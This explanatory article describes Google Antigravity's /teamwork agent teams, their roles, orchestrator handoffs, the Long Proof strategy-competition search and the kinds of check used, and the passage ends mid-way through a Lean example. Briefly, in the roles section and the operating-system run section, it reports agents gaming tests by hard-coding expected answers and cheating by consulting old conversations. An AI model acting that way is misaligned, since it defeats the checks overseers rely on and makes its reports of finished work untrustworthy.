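# Google's /teamwork: teams of AI agents for mathematics, science and software

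## What is /teamwork, and what did Google announce in November 2026?

/teamwork is a command in Antigravity, Google's platform for working with AI agents. A user types the command, states a goal, and leaves a team of agents to work towards it for hours or days. Google intends it for jobs too large for one chatbot conversation, such as writing a research-level proof or converting a large program to another programming language. Some agents produce candidate answers, and others look for faults in them using tools that can test the answers mechanically.

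The user does most of their own work at the start, in a step described by 雷峰网 (Leiphone), a Chinese technology site, in *Google 又把 Agent 玩出新高度* (2026). The user and a main agent agree on the goal, the scope, what the team must deliver and the conditions for counting the result as finished. The main agent writes this up as a task description, and the team takes over only after the user has read and confirmed it. This step matters more than in an ordinary chat, where a person can correct a misunderstanding a minute later. A team that runs unattended for two days on a loosely worded goal can spend both days on the wrong thing.

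### Antigravity, agents and the other basic terms

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a proof checker. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) describes how an agent does a small programming job. The agent reads the project, makes a plan, edits files, runs tests and opens the finished page in a browser. If a check fails, it tries again. The user reviews the changes at the end.

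Antigravity supplies the tools and environment for this. It comes in three forms: a desktop app built around conversations with agents, a code editor with an agent in a side panel, and a command-line program called `agy`. In the ordinary set-up that Copes describes, the project's files stay on the user's computer and commands run there, while Antigravity sends the prompts and relevant code to the model on Google's servers, or on Anthropic's if the user has chosen a Claude model. The platform began as a tool for programmers, but new users can now choose science as their kind of work, and a second layout for research and writing hides the code.

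An agent team is several agents with different roles working on one task under a coordinating agent called the orchestrator. The orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts and collects the results, but writes no code itself. A pattern is a ready-made way of organising a team for one kind of task. 雷峰网 lists a Long Proof pattern for research mathematics, a Distributed Coding pattern for software work that spans many files, and an Iterative Coding pattern for code whose parts depend closely on one another. Each pattern sets the roles, what each agent may work on, what a stage must deliver before the next begins, and what happens when a stage fails.

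A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that providers use to measure and bill the use of a model. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Long projects fill it quickly, so a team has to keep its plans and findings in files that new agents can read, rather than in one ever-growing conversation.

Google uses the term "falsifier" for anything used to try to show that a candidate answer is wrong. It may be a critic agent, a simulator, or a test suite, which is a set of automatic tests that a program must pass. In mathematics the strictest falsifier is a proof checker, and the one that recurs in Google's results is Lean. This is a programming language in which a mathematician or an agent can write a proof in enough detail for a small trusted program to check every step.

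### From the first release to the November post

Google released Antigravity as a free public preview for Windows, macOS and Linux on November 18, 2025, together with its Gemini 3 model (Smith, 2025, *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*, Fortune). According to TechBriefly (2025), agents could already use the code editor, the command line and the browser directly, and several could run at once without constant supervision. VentureBeat described the aim as moving agents from remote control to real independence. The coordination that agents need to work as a team came half a year later.

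Google released it as /teamwork-preview on May 19, 2026, with version 2.0 of the platform. In the launch post, *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)*, Google (2026) distinguished between following along to correct agents and giving them a task and walking away. Google argued that earlier models had not been intelligent enough for anyone to trust them to work unattended, and that its Gemini 3.5 models made it worth trying.

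In the main demonstration, 93 agents built an operating system from a single prompt, and it could run a version of the game Doom. The agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from Google's cheaper line, and called it 15,314 times. They read over 339 million tokens of input. Including cached text, output and the model's intermediate reasoning, the total was more than 2.6 billion tokens, or roughly 170,000 per call, which helps explain why context windows are a practical problem. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed at the same task.

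The operating system is weak evidence of originality, and Google was fairly open about this. Bare-bones operating systems are a common undergraduate project and many are publicly available, so the model may well have learned from them. This one lacked floating-point arithmetic and sandboxing, among many other features, and Google did not claim that the code was as good as that of experienced developers. The run did show that a large team of agents could carry a project through to a working result without human correction. Google also wrote that it had used no special version of the product, only features available to any user of Antigravity 2.0, plus many thousands of lines of prompts. The new command gave customers the same setup.

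People outside Google could use the tool from May. At first they needed the most expensive subscription and had to keep their computer awake while the team was running. In June, an Australian customer was trying to work out whether a local plan qualified, in the thread *The /teamwork-preview slash command* on Google's developer forum. By then Mohan, who leads Antigravity, had announced that the command was open to all paying users and warned that it can consume a lot of tokens. He also said that users had built projects with teams of more than 100 agents.

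In its next announcement, on August 31, Google (2026) described Teamwork as a framework in which teams of agents "collaborate, critique, and iterate over hours or days", and reported work done with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The work included results on seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, among them a conjecture of Donald Knuth's with a proof verified in Lean. It also included a processor simulator and speed improvements that were accepted into two open-source software libraries.

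Google changed the models again in the autumn. On September 30, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced Argon as Google's frontier model for programming, office work and cyber defence. Google rolled it out on October 13 and built Antigravity into its Gemini app for Mac computers the same day, as Li (2026) reported in *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*. On October 15, Fraga (2026), in *Google quer transformar uma única instrução em uma equipe inteira de agentes*, still introduced the command to Brazilian readers as "Teamwork Preview". By November 11, Google's documentation listed the command as /teamwork.

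### The announcement of November 13, 2026

Two days later Vahab Mirrokni, a vice president at Google Research, published Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*. The post names four fields in which the teams had worked on open problems: mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering. (Systems software is the layer beneath ordinary applications, such as operating systems and video decoders.)

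Neither /teamwork nor /boost was new when Google published the post. Customers had had access to /teamwork for almost six months under its preview name, and Google's documentation had a page on /boost by September 1. Some coverage still gave the impression that /teamwork was new. Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, one of the fullest accounts of the post, describes Google as presenting "two new commands" that day.

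From that day, Cornelißen reports, outside users could use Gemini 4 models with both commands and with Deep Review, a tool that gives feedback on documents. Google also offered some academics free access to its highest tier. The new results were larger in scale than those of August. A team using Gemini 4 Argon took two weeks to convert the remaining C++ code of Zircon, an operating-system kernel, into about 800,000 lines of Rust. In chemistry, according to 雷峰网, 30 agents worked on identifying molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, the signals that a sample's atoms give off in a strong magnetic field.

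Google promised more patterns in the following weeks. One of them, Rewrite, moves a program to another language module by module and tests it against the original, unaltered test suite. Google illustrated Rewrite with the conversion of Zircon, the most striking software result, but described the pattern as "soon to be available". In mid-November, outside programmers therefore had the command and the newer models, but not the pattern behind that conversion.

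Mirrokni also said that "All of this work is done in collaboration with human experts". In May, by contrast, the selling point of the operating system was that nobody had touched it after the first prompt. The two claims are compatible, since a team can run unattended for days between one expert choosing a problem and another reading the answer. But Mirrokni's statement does rule out the simplest reading of the headlines, that someone types a famous problem into Antigravity and comes back to a solution. Mirrokni didn't specify how the work was divided, and "collaboration" could mean picking a promising question or, quite differently, supplying the key idea halfway through.

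Press coverage of /teamwork also includes results that do not belong to it. Much of 雷峰网's article is about a proof of the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's covering conjecture, a problem in geometry. Google obtained the proof with an experimental set-up of agents running on another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and the article notes that Google did not label this as a standard /teamwork run.

### /boost and /swarm

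Antigravity has two other commands that put more than one agent on a task, and they are easily confused with /teamwork. One of them, /boost, is a lighter loop of solving and checking. Google recommends it in *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* for tricky bugs, algorithmic problems and difficult restructuring of code. The agents first settle on a goal and a strategy, then carry out and verify the work in parallel, and finally combine the results. The parallel phase may suit some jobs better than others. According to Cornelißen, Google said in the November post that it had reviewed old runs and found that, for tightly connected code, successive rounds of writing and revising worked better than dividing the job among agents.

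/swarm is the newest of the three, and Google still labels it a preview. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes how a user starts a group of named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. According to the copy of the changelog in Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), /swarm came with version 2.31.0 of Antigravity on November 9, 2026, four days before Mirrokni's post.

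## How does a team of agents divide a long task?

A large job is hard to divide among agents because the pieces depend on one another. 雷峰网 points out that a lemma (an intermediate result) that one agent proves may change the route of an entire proof. A change to one module of a program may also break several others that use it. If each agent finished its own piece and a main agent joined them at the end, the pieces would often not fit. /teamwork therefore separates planning, writing and checking, and puts one agent in charge of how the pieces relate.

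### The seven roles of May 2026

Google described seven roles when it released the preview. The user's request first reaches the Sentinel, which Google compares to a front-desk manager. The Sentinel puts the request into a structured form, starts the Orchestrator and supervises the run until it ends. It is not allowed to write code, analyse logs or make technical decisions. This probably keeps its context from filling up with technical detail, so that at least one agent still has the original request in its context when the work is done.

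The Orchestrator breaks the requirements into milestones and assigns them. It never writes code or runs a build, the step that turns source code into a working program. Before any code exists, an Explorer reads the requirements and the logs of earlier work and writes a strategy for the Orchestrator to act on. Explorers do not write code either. The Worker writes the code according to the strategy, builds the program and runs its tests.

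The other three agents check the Worker's work. Suppose the milestone is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and finds files. The Reviewer checks the design, the unusual cases and the interface. For example, if the rest of the system expects to open a file by its name, the new code has to allow that. The Critic tries to break the filesystem, perhaps by filling the disk halfway through a write, and looks for situations the existing tests do not cover. The Auditor checks whether the work is genuine, because a Worker can pass a test by writing the expected answer into the program.

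No agent approves code that it wrote. Google says only that it moved away from a single agent "wearing many hats", but there are two probable reasons. An agent that has just written some code still has its own reasoning in its context, including any mistaken assumptions, and is likely to read the code in that light, whereas a Reviewer can start from the code and the requirements alone. The Worker's instructions also push it towards finishing, which makes it a poor judge of whether the work is finished. The Orchestrator has the same problem, so when it concludes that all milestones are complete, the system forces a final audit before the Sentinel notifies the user.

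This separation has limits when every role runs on the same model. A fresh context helps against a wrong assumption that one agent picked up, but much less against something the model gets wrong every time. MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), a breakdown of Google's main demonstration, argues that 93 copies of one Worker would all agree on the same mistake, and that giving agents different objectives forces them to disagree. That seems plausible, but Google's post doesn't compare the full team with one that lacks, say, the Reviewer, so it is hard to tell how much each role contributes.

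### How the roles have changed

The later version, as 雷峰网 describes it, keeps most of the names but moves some of the duties.

| Job | May 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the goal with the user | Sentinel | Main agent; the user confirms |
| Start and supervise the project | Sentinel | Sentinel hands over to the Project Orchestrator |
| Set milestones and assign work | Orchestrator | Project Orchestrator |
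| Study the problem | Explorer | Explorer, with read-only access |
| Write the code | Worker | Worker |
| Check the design and the reasoning | Reviewer | Critic |
| Try to break the result | Critic | Challenger |
| Check that the work is genuine | Auditor | Auditor, using the record of what agents did |
| Accept the finished whole | Sentinel, after a final audit | Success Auditor |

雷峰网 does not mention a Reviewer. It may have left the role out, but Google may well have renamed it, because the new Critic does much of what the Reviewer did in May. The Challenger looks for counterexamples and for faults at the limits of what the code or argument should handle. A counterexample is a case that proves a general claim false, such as a list that a sorting program puts in the wrong order. The role is therefore useful in mathematics as well as in programming, where the May version of the team began.

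The Success Auditor looks more like a real addition, because it tests the finished project from end to end, and a project can pass every milestone and still fail as a whole. The roles may also vary from job to job, since each pattern has its own, and a team working on a long proof organises its search in its own way.

### Keeping a run going for days

A language model has no memory between calls. Each time an agent acts, the system sends the model the agent's conversation so far, and the conversation grows with every step. The Orchestrator is especially exposed to this, because the agents that it starts send reports back to it. Google's solution is to replace the Orchestrator before its context window fills:

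1. The Orchestrator keeps count of the agents it has started.
2. When the count reaches a limit, it writes its complete state to handoff files.
3. It stops its own background tasks.
4. It starts a successor with the same goals and permissions.
5. The successor reads the files and resumes the work, and the old Orchestrator shuts down.

The trigger is the number of agents, not the number of tokens. Google does not explain why, but the number of agents is presumably a simple proxy for how full the context is. In the later version, according to 雷峰网, the workspace holds the project's goals, plan, progress, dependencies and verification records. A new Orchestrator starts from these rather than from the old one's chat history.

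The obvious alternative to a handover is to summarise the long conversation and carry on with the same agent. A handover can lose information, although MCP Directory prefers it on the grounds that a structured handoff loses none. Whatever the old Orchestrator fails to write down is lost unless its successor can recover it from the code and the logs. An error in the files is worse, because the successor may treat it as settled. If the old Orchestrator marked a broken module as finished, the new one may build on it for hours. The verification records should help, because they show the successor which milestones another agent has checked.

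Saved state probably also explains why a team can resume after an interruption. Google says that if the user's quota runs out midway, the user can buy more credits and type "Continue", and the team picks up where it stopped. A customer who tried the preview in June complained in *The /teamwork-preview slash command* that one run had left about 50 of the team's saved files in the project's working directory, and asked for a setting to put them in a separate folder.

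Google's system also replaces agents that get stuck. An agent may enter an infinite loop, or wait for a compiler that has hung or for data that never arrives. It cannot report the problem while it is stuck, and other agents may need its result before they can continue. Agents therefore record their progress in files, and a scheduled task (a cron job) regularly checks the time of the last update. If an agent's last update is too old, the Sentinel shuts that agent down and starts a replacement.

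Google did not say how old a progress file must be before the check treats its agent as stopped. A short limit would kill agents that are waiting for a slow build, while a long one would waste hours on agents that have stopped. The check would also miss an agent that repeats the same work while updating its progress file. The customer with the 50 files described a failure like this, in which the team spent most of its time running tests and second-guessing itself, and made little progress on restructuring a program that runs language models across two kinds of processor. Antigravity completed the job from the same instructions without the new command. This is one person's account of one early run.

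In the later version, each agent also receives only the files and tools that its part requires. Cornelißen reports that this is meant to stop the context from drifting during tasks that last several days. An agent repairing a keyboard driver gains little from reading the filesystem's source code, and the extra text may lead it to take on another agent's work. Unneeded files also use tokens. A 10,000-token file that stays in an agent's context for 150 calls adds 1.5 million tokens to the total, although providers charge less for repeated text.

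Limiting an agent's tools also makes its role harder to break. An agent without any tool for changing files cannot change them, even if it ignores an instruction not to write code. It isn't clear from Google's May post how much the first version's limits relied on tools and how much on its many thousands of lines of prompts. Either way, the permissions the user set for the project apply to the whole team.

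However, an agent that sees only its own part of the task cannot easily notice a conflict with another part. The team therefore depends on the Orchestrator to divide the task sensibly, and on whichever agent checks the interfaces between the parts.

### The operating-system run

Google's agents built an operating system in May, and Google published enough figures about it to work out what a typical agent did. The agents wrote the kernel (the core that controls the machine), process and memory management, the filesystem, and the video and keyboard drivers. The run took 12 hours, according to a Google post on X quoted by MCP Directory. The agents started from scratch, after those in an earlier run had cheated by consulting old conversations.

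| | Whole run | Average per agent (93) | Average per call (15,314) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 15,314 | about 165 | – |
| Input tokens, without cached text | 339 million | 3.6 million | 22,000 |
| All tokens | 2.6 billion | 28 million | 170,000 |
| Cost at list prices | $916.92 | $9.86 | 6 cents |

Google did not break the figures down by role, and individual agents surely differed widely from the averages. A Worker writing the memory manager probably made many more calls than an Explorer that wrote one strategy and stopped.

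The agents' average context was probably several times larger than 22,000 tokens, the number of input tokens per call from which MCP Directory concludes that the contexts were nowhere near full. That number is based on Google's figure of 339 million, which leaves out cached text, meaning text that the provider has already processed in an earlier call and can reuse at a lower price. Cached text still takes up room in the context window. Google did not publish how the remaining 148,000 tokens per call divide between cached text, output and the model's intermediate reasoning. The overall price, about 35 cents per million tokens, suggests that most of them were cached text, because providers charge far more for output. If so, the handovers between Orchestrators were probably useful.

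The same confusion affects comparisons of cost. MCP Directory endorses a Reddit user's calculation that the run would have cost $65,000 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The user multiplied all 2.6 billion tokens by $25 per million, Anthropic's price for output. With most of the tokens cached, the bill would have been far smaller, though probably still well above Google's. A different model would also have needed a different number of calls.

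Google's figure of $916.92 covers one successful run. It does not include the earlier attempts or the time Google's staff spent writing the instructions for the seven roles. Customers who use the finished command don't have to write those instructions, so for them the figure is a fair guide to the cost of this one job. It is a less useful estimate of what it cost to get a team of agents to build an operating system for the first time.

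Google's post on X described 93 "parallel" agents, but the published figures do not show how much of the work ran in parallel. With 15,314 calls in 12 hours, a new call began every 2.8 seconds on average. If a typical call lasted 30 seconds, about 11 would have been in progress at any moment. For 93 to be in progress throughout, the average call would need to last more than four minutes. MCP Directory's argument that the agents mostly took turns is circular. It says that 15,314 calls of three seconds each would fill the 12 hours, but it got the three seconds by dividing the 12 hours by the number of calls.

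Besides floating-point arithmetic (the usual way for computers to handle fractions) and sandboxing (which isolates programs so that a faulty or hostile one does less damage), the finished system lacked:

- hardware acceleration, such as the use of a graphics chip
- complex multi-threading, in which a program runs several strands of work at once
- just-in-time compilation, which turns code into machine instructions while a program is running
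- complex audio and video decoding

Doom suited the system's limits because it dates from 1993, when games didn't need any of these. A current web browser would need most of them.

The run is also weak evidence that the seven roles themselves helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure suggests that the model mattered a great deal, and Google did not report a result for a single agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash.

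### Reproducing AlphaZero

Google's second test, which was closer to research, was to have a team of agents reproduce AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The agents wrote the training software with JAX and Flax, two of Google's machine-learning libraries. They then trained a neural network from scratch through self-play, on large clusters of Google's TPU chips, and built an application for playing against it. Google describes the human input as minimal, a slightly weaker claim than it made for the operating system.

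Google argued that this was no "simple regurgitation", because the same software could run small training jobs on a local machine and intensive ones for a nine-by-nine board on the clusters. That is a sign of competent engineering but weak evidence of originality, because DeepMind published the method years ago and programmers have since released many versions of their own. Google called the agents' version "light" and "playable" but didn't report how well it plays. It also claimed the test had shown that complex machine-learning engineering is possible at a fraction of the traditional cost, but it didn't publish the cost of the run.

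Teams also built a photo editor, a messaging application and a platform for several people to work together. Google considered them usable starting points but said they fell short of commercial products in fidelity, scale and security.

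## How does the team search for a proof?

In the Long Proof pattern, which /teamwork uses for research mathematics, agents compare possible routes to a proof and look for flaws in them before any agent starts writing the proof. They do this because nobody can list the main parts of an unproved theorem's proof in advance, as a programmer could for an operating system. The parts depend on the route, and a lemma on that route may turn out to be false.

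Researchers at Google developed the pattern under the name Stellar Colosseum. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, explain how it works and report that Google has since built it into Teamwork. The method does not depend on a particular model, and they ran it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean, though they can run programs to test individual claims. Leaving out some detail, the procedure is:

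```
known = empty; draft = none; review = none

repeat:
    repeat:                                         # Stage 1: strategies
        strategy = compete("propose a strategy")
        add lemmas, failures and references to known
    until the readiness gate passes strategy

    plan = compete("split strategy into sections")  # Stage 2: plan

    while plan has empty sections:                  # Stage 3: sections
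        for each empty section whose dependencies
        are complete, in parallel:
            text = compete("prove this section")
            if a local reviewer accepts text: put it in plan
            otherwise: give text and objections to the next try

    draft = plan
    review = verify(draft)
    while review rejects draft but strategy still looks sound:
        draft = compete("repair the faults in review")
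        review = verify(draft)

    if review accepts draft: return draft
    # Stage 4: known, draft and review pass to the next round

compete(task):
    versions = many separate attempts at task,
               using known, draft and review
    attach a critic's objections to each version
    while more than one version remains:
        versions = fewer new versions, each based on a random
                   sample of old ones and their objections
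        attach a critic's objections to each version
    return the last version with its objections
```

### Strategies and their critics

In the first stage, an agent fills in a strategy card instead of writing a proof. The card gives one main route, at most two alternatives, the lemmas most likely to be false and the first serious obstacle. The agent must also separate what it has proved from its conjectures.

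Each card then goes to a critic, whose only task is to refute it. The critic starts with the weakest central lemma. It looks for counterexamples, theorems used without their conditions, and inequalities that point the wrong way. It may not rewrite or polish the strategy, but it can name the smallest change that would save a false claim. The critic needs a valid argument or a repeatable test to declare a claim false, and a program that crashes counts only as missing evidence.

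The team keeps refuted strategies, along with the objections to them. Other agents then write a smaller set of new strategies, basing each on a random sample of old ones and their critics' reports. They can combine two strategies, repair one, or keep an unpopular one as an alternative, but they must answer each serious objection or pass it on. In tests on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science, Lin and colleagues started with 32 strategies and reduced them to 16, 8, 5 and finally 1.

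The samples overlap, so most strategies appear in more than one. When agents reduce *m* strategies to *m′* and each agent reads *k* of the old ones, an old strategy appears in *m′k/m* samples on average. If they reduce 32 strategies to 16 using samples of five, the average is 2.5. The chance that a particular strategy appears in no sample is (27/32)¹⁶, or about 7%, so on average about two of the first 32 strategies drop out before any merging agent has read them.

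The team merges ideas instead of voting on them because a vote, though simpler, would favour whatever idea the model produces most often. Merging also lets the team use part of a good idea.

An agent called the readiness gate then decides whether the remaining strategy is firm enough to plan around. A hard lemma can still be open, as long as the card states exactly what the lemma claims, what it is for and how someone might prove it. If settling the lemma could force a change of route, the strategy goes back for more exploration.

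### From a strategy to a full draft

A planning agent turns the approved strategy into the outline of a paper, with one section for each subproblem and a gap where its proof will go. For each section, it lists the earlier sections that the proof may use. These links form a dependency graph with no loops, so no section can rely on itself, even indirectly. Agents can work at the same time on sections whose dependencies are complete.

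Mathematicians often arrange long proofs this way anyway. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (Chen, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) first proves a special case, then uses it to prove the general theorem. The Rewrite pattern applies a similar rule to software. According to Cornelißen, agents convert a module only when everything it depends on compiles.

Dividing the proof also lets the team write a longer one than a model can produce in a single response. For one of Donald Knuth's problems, the method produced drafts of 46 and 75 pages.

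In the third stage, 16 candidate solutions to a section compete as the strategies did, and agents reduce them to one. An agent that cannot finish a section must mark the gap. The critic classes each attempt as ready, conditional or rejected, and an attempt with a marked gap cannot be classed as ready. If the final version fails its local review, the agents try the section again, given the failed text and the objections. They do not change other sections that are already finished.

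Several agents then check the assembled proof against the original problem. Even if each section is sound separately, the whole proof can still be wrong, for example because a symbol changes meaning between sections or a case is missing. One concrete, fatal error is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve of it. A proof may still be wrong even if the reviewers find no fault. The reviewers link each fault they find to a section, and the team either repairs the draft or, if the central idea has failed, returns to exploring strategies.

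The plan is the least flexible part of the search. When a section fails, the agents retry the same subproblem with the same dependencies, even if it failed because the planner put two difficult claims into one section. During repairs, they can reword or delete sections of the outline, but they cannot add or reorder sections. Lin and colleagues propose a future version that could split a failed subproblem or insert an intermediate one.

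### What passes to the next round

A rejected draft passes to the next round in full, together with the review. The draft is only a small part of what the team has worked out, however, so another agent, the curator, reads the strategies and the critics' reports and keeps a shared knowledge directory. It records:

- lemmas, with their conditions and supporting arguments
- failed approaches, with the exact point of failure and the conditions under which a variant might still work
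- references to earlier research
- observations, such as a regularity that turned up in a computation

The next agent needs details about a failed approach to know which parts of it are still usable. The team went through 15 rounds of exploration on Paul Erdős's problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Lin and colleagues credit the directory with keeping that search coherent, but they did not report a run without it, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of the extra rounds.

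### A small example

As an invented example, suppose a team must prove that *n*⁵ − *n* is a multiple of 240 for every odd whole number *n*. For *n* = 3 it is 240, and for *n* = 5 it is 3,120, or 13 × 240. One agent could easily prove this alone, but the exercise is small enough to show every step. Three agents, Ada, Ben and Cleo, propose strategies.

Ada plans to show that if the claim holds for one odd number, it also holds for the next. Her critic finds no error, but points out that this requires a proof that 10*n*⁴ + 40*n*³ + 80*n*² + 80*n* + 30 is a multiple of 240 for every odd *n*, which looks no easier than the original problem.

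Ben claims that *n*⁵ − *n* equals the product of the five consecutive numbers from *n* − 2 to *n* + 2. His critic refutes this with *n* = 3, where *n*⁵ − *n* is 240 but the product is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. The critic adds that the two expressions always differ by 5(*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1).

Cleo factors *n*⁵ − *n* into (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1)(*n*² + 1). She plans to show that it is a multiple of 16, 3 and 5, and therefore of 16 × 3 × 5 = 240. Her critic objects only that she has not justified the last step.

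The merging agent takes Cleo's route but uses Ben's corrected formula for the factor 5. Among five consecutive numbers, one is always a multiple of 5, so their product is too. The difference that Ben overlooked is also a multiple of 5, and therefore so is *n*⁵ − *n*. Ben's refuted strategy has supplied a lemma. The readiness gate passes the merged strategy on condition that the unjustified step gets its own section, and the planner produces this outline:

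| Section | What it must prove | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *n*⁵ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1)(*n*² + 1) | – |
| 2 | It is a multiple of 16 | 1 |
| 3 | It is a multiple of 3 | 1 |
| 4 | It is a multiple of 5 | – |
| 5 | It is a multiple of 240 | 2, 3, 4 |

Work on sections 1 and 4 can begin at once. Section 1 takes one line of algebra, and section 3 follows because one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. On a real problem, the planner would avoid sections this small.

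Section 2 has two competing solutions. One uses the fact that *n* − 1, *n* + 1 and *n*² + 1 are all even, which gives a factor of 8. The other uses the fact that *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8, but it leaves out *n*² + 1. The critics reject both because each proves only divisibility by 8, and the section needs 16. The merging agent sees both attempts and the objections, and combines the factor of 8 from the second solution with the factor of 2 from *n*² + 1.

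In section 5, every candidate relies on the lemma that a number divisible by several others is divisible by their product. The lemma is false, because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of 24. The local reviewer rejects the section. The next attempt starts with the failed lemma and the counterexample, and adds the condition that no two of the divisors share a factor greater than 1. The numbers 16, 3 and 5 meet that condition, so the repaired lemma shows that any number divisible by all three is divisible by 240. The other four sections don't need to change.

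The final reviewers accept the proof, and the search ends. If they had found a fatal gap, the next round would have begun with the whole draft, their review and a directory containing Ben's corrected formula. The curator could also have recorded the false lemma with its counterexample, making a new agent less likely to make the same mistake.

### Why the agents start separately, and what it costs

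Ada, Ben and Cleo did not see one another's strategies before the critics had examined them. If they had, Ada and Cleo might have built on Ben's false formula, and the agreement of three agents would have looked like confirmation. Separate attempts also make the team more likely to find a rare good idea. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding the right route, 32 independent attempts have an 81% chance of finding it, compared with 5% if 31 of the agents follow the first.

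However, attempts by the same model are never fully independent, even though Colosseum varies the random seeds, prompt wording, tools and lines of attack. As in the software teams, a critic can still share the model's misconceptions. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this problem, in which a solver and its grader get stuck on the same error. According to Lin and colleagues, the remedy is to take the key claim out of a stalled proof and give it to fresh solvers, which try both to prove and to disprove it.

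Using two models may help too. On TCS-Bench, Colosseum proved 54% of the theorems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, as scored by an automated grader. At least one of the two runs succeeded on 77.3% of the theorems. That is close to the figure of about 79% expected if the failures were statistically independent, so the two runs failed on surprisingly different theorems. Lin and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for two runs of one model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from changing models and how much from trying again.

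Agents that work independently repeat each other's work. On TCS-Bench, the team reduces 32 strategies to 1 in steps, which means writing 62 strategies in all. Each strategy also gets a critic, so one round of exploration takes at least 124 model calls. Each later stage starts with 16 candidates and takes at least 60 calls. At those settings, the exercise about 240 would need roughly 600 calls, including the repair of section 5, for a proof that fits on half a page. The numbers of strategies and candidates are fixed before a run begins, so an easy section gets as many attempts as a hard one.

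Other systems have used far more computation on competition problems. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier method that could take thousands of calls on one problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A system from the Chinese company DeepSeek allowed up to 64,000 calls and 8 billion tokens per problem, which they price at about $3,000.

The shared message board in Antigravity's /swarm command should reduce duplicated work, but a mistaken message can reach the whole group early. The Long Proof pattern also shares findings, through its knowledge directory, so its agents are less independent in later rounds than in the first. If the curator records an error as a lemma, it could mislead all the agents, which is presumably one reason entries keep their sources and caveats.

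### What outside users get

Lin and colleagues do not say that Google reserves any part of the Long Proof pattern for its own staff, but they publish only shortened prompts and leave out implementation details. They report that some searches on open problems began with slightly over 100 strategies, but they do not give the settings for each problem. They also do not say how many attempts a customer's team makes, so a mathematician who uses the command cannot assume that it searches as widely as Google's researchers did.

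When most of the early strategies are variants of one approach, merging can lose a less common one before it has been developed. Lin and colleagues have experimented with grouping strategies by their central idea and running a separate competition within each group, but the published method does not include this step. Their preliminary runs suggest that it can preserve useful minority approaches, but they have not yet worked out how to form the groups, how to divide the computing effort among them or when to merge them.

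## How are the answers checked, and what can a check miss?

An answer that passes a proof checker is much more certain than one that passes a critic agent, although Google calls both falsifiers. This table ranks the main kinds of falsifier by how strongly a pass shows that an answer is correct, weakest first.

| Falsifier | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Critic agent | A model looked for faults and reported none | Any fault the model doesn't recognise |
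| Test suite | The program gives the expected results on the chosen inputs | Every other input |
| Reference program | The program agrees with an existing one on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and faults that both programs share |
| Hardware measurement | The program behaved as measured on a real machine | Other machines and workloads, and anything nobody measured |
| Lean proof | The formal statement follows from Lean's axioms | A formal statement that doesn't say what people meant |

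A critic's approval does not prove that an answer is correct, because the critic may have tried only weak tests. Lin and colleagues tell their critics to attack, and still warn that "failure to find a defect does not establish correctness". A critic's objections are more useful than its approval because another agent can check whether they hold.

Running a program gives better evidence that it works than reading it does. Lin and colleagues had their system write programs for 222 problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site. It solved 213 of them without running the finished programs and 218 when it included that step. But tests cover only the inputs someone chose. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number from 0 to 39, so the claim that it always gives a prime would pass forty tests in a row. For *n* = 40, it gives 1,681, which is 41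 × 41.

A team with a reference program can compare a new program's output with the reference's on any number of inputs, because nobody has to write down the expected results. Cornelißen reports that Google's agents rewrote a video decoder and that the new version's output matches the original's bit for bit. A copy this exact also reproduces the original's bugs, at least on the inputs tried. That is usually acceptable in a conversion, but matching output is not evidence that the original was correct. A simulator can serve as the reference for a physical system, but if its physics is inaccurate, wrong answers can pass the check.

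Where hardware measurements belong in the ranking is debatable. They can expose a wrong assumption that a program and its reference share, because a real machine doesn't depend on either. Google (2026) reported in August that the timing of its agents' processor simulator was within 0.71% of real hardware. But teams also use hardware counters to measure speed, and a fast program can still give wrong results.

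### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however many attempts failed first. Chen and colleagues checked their proof of the Boolean function conjecture in Lean, including the long numerical computations behind it. A sceptical reader can therefore concentrate on the theorem's statement, which takes a few lines, and the definitions behind it, instead of having to trust the numerical software and work through a document of more than 100 pages.

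Somebody still has to read that statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a report on Lean proofs written with an AI assistant, points out that the kernel checks proofs, not statements. The earlier exercise about *n*⁵ − *n* shows what can go wrong. Here are three Lean statements without their proofs. The brackets introduce the number *n* and the assumptions about it, and ∣ means "divides".

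```lean
-- 1. What people meant
theorem intended (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) :
    240 ∣ n^5 - n

-- 2. Also assumes that n is a multiple of 4
theorem vacuous (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) (h4 : 4 ∣ n) :
    240 ∣ n^5 - n

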